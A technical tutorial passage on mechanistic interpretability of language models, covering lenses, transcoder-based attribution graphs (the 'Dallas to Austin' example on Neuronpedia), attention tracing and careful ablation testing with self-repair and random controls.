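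Being able to read a word from an intermediate state also doesn't prove that later layers use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a readable but unused word to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In the question about the state containing Dallas, Zahedi and colleagues could read "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, from layer 23, at the last word of the prompt. When they replaced the intermediate state at the city's name, the model gave the new U.S. state's capital in 92% of cases. The same replacement at the last word produced that capital in at most 8% of cases.

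They conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at "Dallas". That is probably right, but the low figure may partly reflect the method. In their own tests, J-lens directions were poor at changing the last token's output until near the top of the model. On the Dallas question, the replacement at the last word did make the model answer "California" instead of naming a capital.

A more striking result in the paper also leaves open whether the model uses the information that the lens reads. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma to answer questions step by step, then looked for the final answer in the states of the question itself, before the model had written any reasoning. For simple factual questions that the model got right, the answer was the J-lens's top word in at least one of these states in 92% of cases, compared with at most 5% for a plausible wrong answer. For questions that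 combined two facts, the figure was 43%. The model might still have worked the answer out again from its written steps, so the result doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the final answer. The researchers didn't test whether altering the early answer changed the final one.

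## Tracing learned features instead of heads and neurons

A researcher may want to know whether a model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin". Heads and neurons are the wrong units for this question if superposition has spread "Texas" over many neurons that also have other functions. A lens may show the word "Texas", but it doesn't show which parts of the model produced or used it.

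Neurons do worst on narrow concepts. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) picked the neuron and the learned feature that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the text that activated each pick most strongly. The feature responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. But on a broader set of 113 classification tasks, neurons matched or beat features in all eight comparisons.

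The *circuit-tracer* library replaces the feed-forward blocks with trained substitutes made of these features, then draws a graph of how the features influenced one another on a single prompt. The substitutes go back to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, developed the graphs.

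### Transcoders

A transcoder takes the same input as a feed-forward block and estimates its output in two steps:

features = f(h · W_enc + b_enc)

estimated output = features · W_dec + b_dec

Here h is the block's input, and f sets negative values (and in some versions small positive ones) to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. A neuron works in much the same way, but a transcoder has far more features than the stream has entries, often 32 times as many, and training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. This encourages each feature to stand for one thing.

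A per-layer transcoder imitates one block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the estimated outputs of that layer's block and all later ones, which shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. Their cross-layer graph replaced the chain with features in layer 1.

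The shorter, cross-layer graph can also be wrong. In the per-layer version, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features kept reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer version doesn't show this. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is easier to read but less accurate.

### Making one prompt linear

Replacing every block with its transcoder changes the model's behaviour, because small errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer test model, the best cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues led to the same top token as the original only about half the time. (They left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

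They therefore build the graph from a corrected version, the local replacement model. This model adds a fixed error vector to each estimated output so that it equals the block's true output. Like the RelP method for scoring neurons, it also freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors. It matches the original model exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that it does so only on the prompt it was built for, because the error vectors are specific to that prompt.

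With everything else frozen, f is the only nonlinear step left, so a feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the tool can calculate each one exactly. The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error vectors, and the logits of likely next tokens. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes enough next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. It can also trace the difference between two logits, so the graph can show what made one word more likely than another, which an information-flow route cannot.

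### From one edge to a path

The weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = (activation of s) · (decoder of s · T · encoder of t)

The matrix T combines all the direct paths from s to t, through the residual connection and the frozen attention heads. For a cross-layer feature, the tool sums this product over the layers the feature writes to.

Take an invented stream with two entries. A "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" has an activation of 3 and the decoder vector (2, 1). At the last token, a head puts a weight of 0.5 on "Dallas" and copies the vector without changing it, so (1, 0.5) arrives for each unit of activation. A "say Austin" feature there has the encoder vector (0.5, 1). The match is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the edge is 3 × 1 = 3. Suppose the feature also has three other inputs:

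| Source | Edge into "say Austin" | Share of input, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 50% |
| "Capital" feature | 1.5 | 25% |
| Opposing feature | −0.5 | 8% |
| Error node | 1 | 17% |

The edges sum to 5, which is the activation of "say Austin" if it has no offset. If each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit of "Austin", the feature adds 2. Suppose "Dallas" also adds 1 directly and another error node adds 1. "Say Austin" then supplies half of the logit's input, and "Texas" supplies half of the input to "say Austin", so the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" to the answer carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the influence. Adding up all the paths from a node gives its total influence. A user can then compare nodes in different layers, which the one-step importance scores don't allow.

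Ignoring the signs makes the shares add up to 100%, but it also lets a feature that works against the answer rank highly, so the user has to check the edge's sign.

The same calculation shows how much the graph leaves unexplained. In the example, errors account for 33% of the influence, 25% directly and 8% through "say Austin". If all other paths lead back to the prompt, the replacement score is the remaining 67%. A second measure, completeness, gives partial credit for the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from errors.

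The unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. By default, version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* keeps enough of the most influential nodes to cover 80% of total influence, and enough of the most influential edges to cover 98%. On one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, with removed nodes counted as errors. A looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

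These scores also help in choosing a transcoder. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. But *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which averaged over 100 prompts, found an advantage of only 0.04 for its best cross-layer design, and another did no better than the per-layer design. A per-layer set is also easier to train, and it is good enough for a first graph.

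### The Dallas question on Neuronpedia

A session on Neuronpedia starts with "+ New Graph". The user selects Gemma-2 2B, types "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and gets a graph within seconds. From there:

1. Click the "Austin" output. A side panel lists the nodes that contribute most to it.
2. Click one of those features to see the text that activates it most and the tokens it promotes.
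3. Pin useful nodes with Ctrl+click (Cmd+click on a Mac), which copies them to a separate panel.
4. Hold G and click on pinned nodes that do the same job. This combines them into a group, called a supernode, which the user can name.

In the annotated graph that *circuit-tracer* links to, the "Texas" group contains six features, all at the token "Dallas" in layers 4 to 20. A second group, for saying a capital city, has four features at the final "is", in layers 7 to 21. The graph suggests that the model identifies the state at "Dallas" and produces a capital at the end. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found shortcuts straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" on a reworded version of the question (*The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, 2025).

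People use their own judgement to group features and name the groups. Neuronpedia labels features automatically, but the labels can be poor. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a layer-21 feature that is also one of the four in the capital-city group. An older labelling method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code, and a newer one labelled it "cities". Neither label mentions capitals, so it helps to read the example texts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of the grouping, and Neuronpedia can display the resulting groups.

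To test the proposed steps, the user clicks "Steer" and changes the strength of a group. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tried this on both steps:

- Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas".
- Suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York.
- Adding a "California" feature, which wasn't in the original graph, changed it to "Sacramento".

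The first two results fit the proposed steps well. Without the "capital" group, the model names the state instead of its capital. It still names a capital without the "Texas" group, but one from the wrong state.

The library's developers ran a similar test in code. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original values. "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" rose to 30%. The test shows that these features can control which state's capital the model names. It is weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on them, because the changes are far outside what the prompt itself produces and because the shortcuts also exist.

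### What needs a notebook

With the browser version alone, users can make a graph, label it, steer Gemma-2 2B and share the result as a link. They can also upload graphs made elsewhere. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited prompts to 64 tokens and didn't allow steering on that model.

Users need a notebook for most other models and for experiments that the page doesn't offer. For example, the developers gave Gemma the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" and kept its "Spanish" features at −2 times their normal values while it generated text, and it continued in English. The library can also change features without first building a graph.

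For models larger than Gemma-2 2B, the developers recommend up to 40 GB of graphics memory. In their paper, they test models of up to 14 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 models in the later package need the NNsight version, which is slower and still experimental. The standard version needs the whole model on one graphics processor. Longer prompts also take more time and memory because each extra token adds more active features. By default, the tool limits a graph to 7,500 active features.

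### Errors, missing features and the choice of transcoder

An error node has no inputs, so a path that reaches one can't go any further back, which can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which is also common in attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

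The graph also shows only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless the model recognises the subject of a question. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because something switched these features off, so the standard graph leaves them out. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin". A contrastive prompt can therefore be useful even though the tracer needs only one prompt.

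A more basic problem is that the features depend on the transcoder as well as on the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes more than once and checked which features reappeared. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 30% of the features had a close match in another training run, compared with only about 2% in transcoders with a million. Two researchers with separately trained transcoders could therefore trace the same prediction in the same model and get graphs made mostly of different features.

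Many of the recurring features closely matched a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that these "neuron features" are the only part of a transcoder that reliably corresponds to the original block. Their counts support this less well for the largest transcoders, where about half of the recurring features matched no neuron. Still, in 12 of the 13 public transcoders they examined, neuron features made up at least 40% of the graph's nodes in the last third of the layers. Tracing neurons directly may therefore show much the same thing for late layers, without a transcoder.

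Larger transcoders can also split a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues give a related example from addition, where attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of inputs, such as numbers ending in 6 and 9. Other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, so the features may reproduce the right sums while hiding this simpler structure.

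One easy check is to trace the prompt again with another set of transcoders. Gemma-2 2B has at least three in the library, one per-layer and two cross-layer. If a "Texas" step appears with all three, it is less likely to be an accident of training.

### Why attention moved

Like an information-flow route, the graph can show what a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the main step, which is that an induction head attended to that word because it also came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, without showing how the model determined that 1945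 was right.

The heads are also missing, because each edge adds together everything that arrives through any of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a case in GPT-2 where more than forty heads carried one feature's influence on another. Finding out which head carried the information requires the methods in the earlier sections.

In principle, features can explain attention too. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to position j from position i is the product of a query and a key. If each of these is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

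score(i, j) = sum over pairs of (feature at i) · (feature at j) · (weight of the pair)

Suppose an "Aunt" feature has strength 2 at the second "Aunt", and a "comes after Aunt" feature has strength 3 at "Sally". If the head gives this pair a weight of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. A "sadness" feature of strength 1 paired with a "name" feature of strength 2 might have a weight of 0.1 and add only 0.2. Ranking the pairs by how much they add shows why the head attended to "Sally". The number of pairs makes this difficult, since 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs.

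Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this kind of explanation to Anthropic's graphs. The public version comes from OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, which also replaces the attention layers with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), a set of many small attention units of which only a few are active at a time. In an early test on a two-layer model, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined Lorsa with transcoders and produced a clear graph of induction, the behaviour in the "Aunt Sally" example, but the model was too limited to show much else.

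In Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, Lorsa units appear as triangles among the round transcoder features. Selecting a triangle lists the single features and the pairs of features that contributed most to its attention from one position to another, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Lin and colleagues show the Dallas graph redone this way. This method is the best public answer to the "Aunt Sally" problem, but it adds a second trained approximation, with its own errors. A Lorsa unit is also not one of the model's own heads, so finding one doesn't show which heads to ablate.

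### Goodfire's test on a known mechanism

For most prompts, nobody knows what the right graph looks like. The greater-than task is an exception because Hanna and colleagues had already found neurons in GPT-2 Small that together promote years after the start year and suppress earlier ones. The task also relies heavily on feed-forward blocks, which transcoders replace. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a cross-layer transcoder would recover this mechanism.

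They trained one with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text. About 79 features were active per token, and the full replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. They made a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. To see what each feature did, they ran the prompt with about a hundred start years and calculated how much the feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year.

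Many of the features clearly concerned larger numbers, but they didn't behave like the neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Others were very narrow, including one that affected the answer only for start years from 06 to 14 and another only for 11. One fairly influential feature worked against the task by promoting small numbers.

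Some features had no obvious connection with the task. One promoted multiples of five. Another promoted even end years after odd start years, and in ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that this feature represents opposition in general, but that claim needs more evidence than one feature's examples.

With the transcoder, the researchers therefore found relevant pieces without the many experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed, but they did not find the compact mechanism that Hanna and colleagues described. The study's design probably explains some of the difference. The researchers chose the features on a single start year, which favours features specific to 11, and they suggest that combining scores over many prompts might remove some of the distractors. They also looked only at the final position and calculated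 each feature's direct effect without intervening on it. Lindsey and colleagues think the features' narrowness likely results from training for sparsity, since a transcoder can keep fewer features active at once by using separate ones for different cases.

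## Testing the candidates by intervention

A trace produces candidates, whether they are heads, neurons or learned features. To find out whether the prediction depends on them, a researcher has to change them, rerun the model and see what happens to the answer. A single test of this kind is easy to run and easy to misread, so it helps to follow a fixed procedure:

1. Fix the metric, usually the logit difference between the right answer and one wrong answer, and decide how to average it.
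2. Write pairs of matched prompts with equal numbers of tokens, and set some of the pairs aside.
3. Ablate the candidates and leave everything else intact. If the prediction depends on them, the metric should fall.
4. Ablate everything except the candidates. If they are enough to produce the behaviour, the metric should hold up.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random sets of the same size.
6. Repeat the tests on the pairs set aside in step 2, without changing the candidates.

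The method of averaging in step 1 can also change the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the candidates alone give 3.6 and 1. Dividing the candidates' average by the full model's gives 2.3/2.25, or 102%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 90% and 200%, gives 145%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same pattern when they retested the name-task circuit of Wang and colleagues. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's difference was close to zero. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts, so the spread is worth reporting along with the average.

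### What to put in place of an activation

The three usual replacement values give zero, mean and counterfactual (or resample) ablation. The last uses the component's output on another prompt.

Suppose a head writes (5, 2) at the end of the Mary and John sentence. The first entry raises all names above other words, and the second raises "Mary" above "John". If we ignore later layers, the replacements have these effects:

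| Replacement | New output | Fall in names' lead over other words | Fall in "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Average over many name prompts | (5, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Same sentence with the names' roles swapped | (5, −2) | 0 | 4 |

Mean and counterfactual ablation remove only what varies between prompts, whereas zero ablation also removes what stays the same. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ablation method to fit the question. A researcher can use zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, or mean ablation if they take that for granted and want to know what determines which name it outputs.

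Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation changes which connections a circuit needs. They use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its correct circuit is known in advance. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, whereas counterfactual ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit it. Earlier researchers had given three search algorithms lower scores for missing connections like this one, even though the algorithms searched with counterfactual ablation. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that counterfactual ablation requires, all three scored perfectly.

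Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. Take a neuron whose activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. The dose of a replacement value v is

dose = 2 · (midpoint − v) / (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt)

The dose is 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint of 4, and −1 for the other prompt's activation. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2 × (4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, which goes past the −1 that matches the false statement's activation. On the false statement, it gives 2 × (4 − 0)/(6 − 2) = 2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Zero ablation can therefore hurt the right answer on one prompt and help it on the other.

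These differences are large enough to reverse the ranking of search methods. Seth and colleagues ran CircuitKIT's algorithms on GPT-2 Small with the name task. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the contrastive prompt, EAP-GP (a variant of attribution patching) scored 1.000 and CD-T scored 0.894. When they used zeros instead, CD-T scored 1.000 and EAP-GP only 0.217. This is probably because EAP-GP searches for components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so it can miss general processing that is necessary for both. CD-T uses only the original prompt, and 12 of its top 15 components were feed-forward blocks.

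The replacement used during the search also affects the results. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, describe a method that scores whole paths from the input to the output. On GPT-2 and the name task, it scored 0.72 on a standard benchmark when it removed each path and 2.24 when it substituted counterfactual values. Plain attribution patching scored 1.20, so the choice of replacement determined which method scored higher. The benchmark uses counterfactuals, which favours methods that search the same way. On a Qwen model, however, switching to counterfactual values didn't help.

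For the original name-task circuit, Wang and colleagues reported that 87% of the logit difference remained after mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues got lower scores with counterfactual values, and also when they ablated at every token instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the typical score well above 100%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value, the positions and the units ablated. Using two kinds of ablation is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on the method.

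### Sufficiency and necessity

The usual score for step 4 is faithfulness, as in the test of the verb-agreement neurons:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

If the metric m is 2.7 for the circuit, 3.5 for the intact model and −0.5 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8.

Subtracting m(empty) prevents a circuit from getting credit for a score that the model would reach without it. Suppose m(model) is 3.5 and ablating everything still leaves 2. Dividing 2 by 3.5 would give an empty circuit 57% of the model's score, but its faithfulness is zero. The 87% for the name-task circuit comes from simple division, without subtracting m(empty).

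Faithfulness measures sufficiency, or whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself. Step 3 tests necessity, or whether the behaviour fails without the circuit. Arora and colleagues measure necessity by putting the score of the model without the circuit into the same formula, and they call the result completeness. If removing the circuit in the example leaves a logit difference of 0.3, completeness is (0.3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses a score called "kill", which is higher when removing the circuit does more damage. A score of 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing all the candidates.

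A circuit can pass the test for sufficiency and fail the test for necessity, or the reverse. If two heads each copy "Mary" strongly enough to produce the answer, either is sufficient, and neither is necessary because the other can produce the answer without it. If one head finds the name and another copies it, the prediction requires both heads, so neither is sufficient alone.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar split in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With zero ablation, keeping only a random set of attention heads preserved 52% of the model's accuracy, but removing that set didn't reduce accuracy at all. Keeping only a few heads also removes heads that interfere with the task, so a good sufficiency score can come partly from their removal.

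Removal gave a much clearer result in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looked for the parts of GPT-2 that distinguish living from non-living things. Removing the top-20 circuit reduced the model's faithfulness to 0.014, while the control removals left it at 0.71 or higher.

### Random sets and fair controls

Removing any large set of components may damage a model, so the damage from removing the candidates means little unless it is compared with the damage from removing random sets. Each random set should have the same number of components as the candidate set, of the same kind and preferably from the same layers. Using more random sets makes a chance result less likely. If the candidates were themselves chosen at random, they would do more damage than all of ten random sets about one time in eleven, and more than all of 100 random sets about one time in 101.

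Beating random sets is an easy test to pass, because most components do very little for any one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100.

*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, September 2026) shows how a control can match in size and still be unfair. Its method aims to find important attention routes from a single run of the model. It scores each route from one token to another, through one head, by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the value vector (the information the head reads at the source token). It keeps the 15 highest-scoring routes into the last token, then does the same for the tokens those routes come from, for up to four steps.

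The test sets the chosen attention weights to zero, rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, and measures the drop in the answer's score. It then repeats this for ten random sets with the same number of routes. It uses 100 prompts for each combination of task and model. In the induction task, the model has to continue a repeated pattern.

| Task | Model | Drop without chosen routes | Drop without random routes | Failures out of 100 |
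|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Small | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Choosing a name | GPT-2 Medium | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Choosing a name | Pythia-410M | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

A prompt counts as a failure if removing the chosen routes did no more damage than removing random ones. The method takes little compute. Tracing takes one run and the test takes about a dozen, while patching every head in GPT-2 Small once takes 145.

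But Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that removing their random control routes takes away far less attention than removing the chosen ones. They pick routes partly for their high attention weights, while most random routes have weights close to zero. Suppose 71 chosen routes have an average weight of 0.4 and 71 random ones an average of 0.02. Removing the chosen routes takes away 28.4 units of attention, while removing the random ones takes away only 1.4. Some of the gap between 4.42 and 0.09 comes from this difference, but they haven't measured how much.

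A mass-matched control would fix this by pairing each chosen route with a random one of similar weight. Adding random routes until the total weights match would also work, but this example would need 1,420 of them, so the control would no longer have the same number of routes. Until someone runs such a test, the study is good evidence that the chosen routes matter to the answer, but weak evidence that the method picks better routes than attention weight alone would. The study also tests only removal, so it doesn't show that the routes are sufficient to produce the answer.

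The test also needs new prompts, because a search can pick components that happen to suit the examples it used. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) chose their heads and the amount of damage on 1,000 prompts, then measured the results on 2,000 others. The new prompts should include small changes in form. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a small GPT-2 circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on that kind of sentence. Its faithfulness fell to −0.41 on sentences with added filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people. The circuit was already poor on the original kind of sentence, but on the new ones it favoured the wrong name.

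### Self-repair

Self-repair, in which the rest of the model restores part of a lost effect, can make an important component look unimportant, as it did with the copying head in the toy model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

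McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had earlier removed whole attention layers and found that another layer compensated (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for it to learn backups. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after removing single heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes overcorrected for the removed head, so no fixed correction can undo it.

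Some of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and normalisation scales the rest up by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Counterfactual ablation of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shortened the final vector on 91% of the tested tokens, and zero ablation shortened it on all of them. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the right answer's score even though the head had been supporting that answer.

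Another source of self-repair is that some of GPT-2 Small's heads normally lower the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When a researcher removes the heads that copy "Mary", these suppressing heads lower its score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on the name task to two of them.

Backup heads can also take over when the main heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads that copy the name in GPT-2 Small, and the logit difference of 2.57 changed by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times the damage predicted from the heads' individual effects.

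To find such backups, they remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and score it by how much its effect grows:

score = size of effect without the main heads − size of effect in the intact model

A backup head with an effect of 0.02 in the intact model and 1.10 without the main heads scores 1.08, the difference between the two. A head with an effect of 0.8 in both cases scores zero. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

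They also used a much stricter control than an ordinary random set. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage caused, shift in the model's output, and depth in the model. When they removed those sets instead, the method ranked backups correctly only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. So the loss of the main heads in particular, not just damage of that size, exposes the backups.

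### Repair inside a single attention head

Self-repair can even happen within one head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If a researcher suppresses the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher suppresses both scores.

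Gradients miss these scores as well. The effect of a small change in the attention score of token j is

gradient = s_j · sum over other tokens k of s_k · (g_j − g_k)

where s is a token's attention weight and g is the effect of that weight on the answer. The first two tokens have the same g, so their terms cancel, and the third has no weight. The gradient is therefore zero for both of the tokens that matter. Methods such as attribution patching can then underrate every component that helped direct attention to those tokens.

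Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the cut-offs they chose for "similar" effects and "significant" weights. To address the problem, they flatten the attention weights while calculating gradients, which approximates the effect of removing several scores at once. This method assumes that a change always affects all the interacting scores, which they acknowledge may not hold.

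### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of this compensation comes from components that always oppose the main signal, rather than from a backup switching on. Removing the signal also removes their opposition. Suppose a main neuron adds 3 to the right answer's lead and an opposing component subtracts 1, so the lead is 2. Removing the main neuron's signal also brings the opposing component's contribution to zero. The lead therefore falls by 2 instead of 3, although no component has started doing anything new.

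Varying the dose can separate the two explanations. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the remaining signal, while a backup should stay flat until the signal gets weak enough. For a component's contribution to the right answer, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope · dose

They used three doses, then checked the line at doses in between. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 downstream units had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. They chose the 81 units for weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold for other components. On GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

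Gupta and colleagues instead split the repair into parts. In GPT-2 XL, they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model made up 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the net response of all other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. The known suppressing heads explain only about a third of the repair in that model. The other components may include both backups and further counterweights, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

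They also found less repair in larger models when they removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55, so its logit difference ended slightly higher than before, but in Pythia-12B about 0.38 of the loss remained. A head with a small ablation effect in the smaller model may therefore contribute as much as one with a large effect in the larger model.

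A researcher should compare each candidate's ablation effect with its direct effect. A large direct effect with a small ablation effect suggests self-repair. In that case, ablating the candidates together with any backup or suppressing heads that respond to their removal gives a better idea of what the candidates do.

### The case for not intervening

Ferrando and Voita point out that information-flow routes avoid self-repair because the method makes no interventions. This is an advantage for finding out what the model did on a particular run.

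The method also makes no causal measurement. The paper defines the effect of a patch as the difference between the model's output on an ordinary run and its output after the patch. A route uses only the ordinary run, so it can't provide that difference.

Counterweights also cause problems for the route method. Its formula gives no credit to a term that opposes the sum, so it can omit a counterweight that an ablation test would reveal. Routes are therefore better for choosing candidates than for confirming them. Ablation is still needed, but self-repair means it must be done more carefully.

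### CircuitKIT's six checks

CircuitKIT automates much of this testing. Its six checks catch different errors:

| Check | What it does | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Causal patching | Gives everything outside the circuit its activations from the contrastive prompt | The circuit lacks a part that distinguishes the two prompts |
| Ablation | Replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros or averages | The circuit relies on general processing elsewhere in the model |
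| Stability | Repeats the search on different samples of prompts | The selection is an accident of the sample |
| Robustness | Repeats the patching check on paraphrases and other altered prompts | The result depends on the wording or on one type of contrast |
| Baselines | Compares the circuit with random sets and with the components that have the largest weights | Any set of that size would do as well |
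| Generalisation | Scores the same circuit on a related task | The circuit fits only the original dataset |

The first two checks use the faithfulness formula, but with the full model's score on the contrastive prompt in place of m(empty).

A test on refusals shows why one check isn't enough. Seth and colleagues looked for a circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. The circuit they found recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the patching check, did 1.71 times as well as random sets, and didn't change under paraphrase. But when they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score was −2.61, so the reduced model leaned towards complying. The circuit carries the difference between the two kinds of request, but it can't produce a refusal without the rest of the model.

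The stability score is the number of components that two searches share, divided by the number that appear in either. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 across six model families and two tasks. However, these circuits kept 70% of the model's components, and two random selections of that size would score about 0.54. Smaller circuits would be a harder test of stability.

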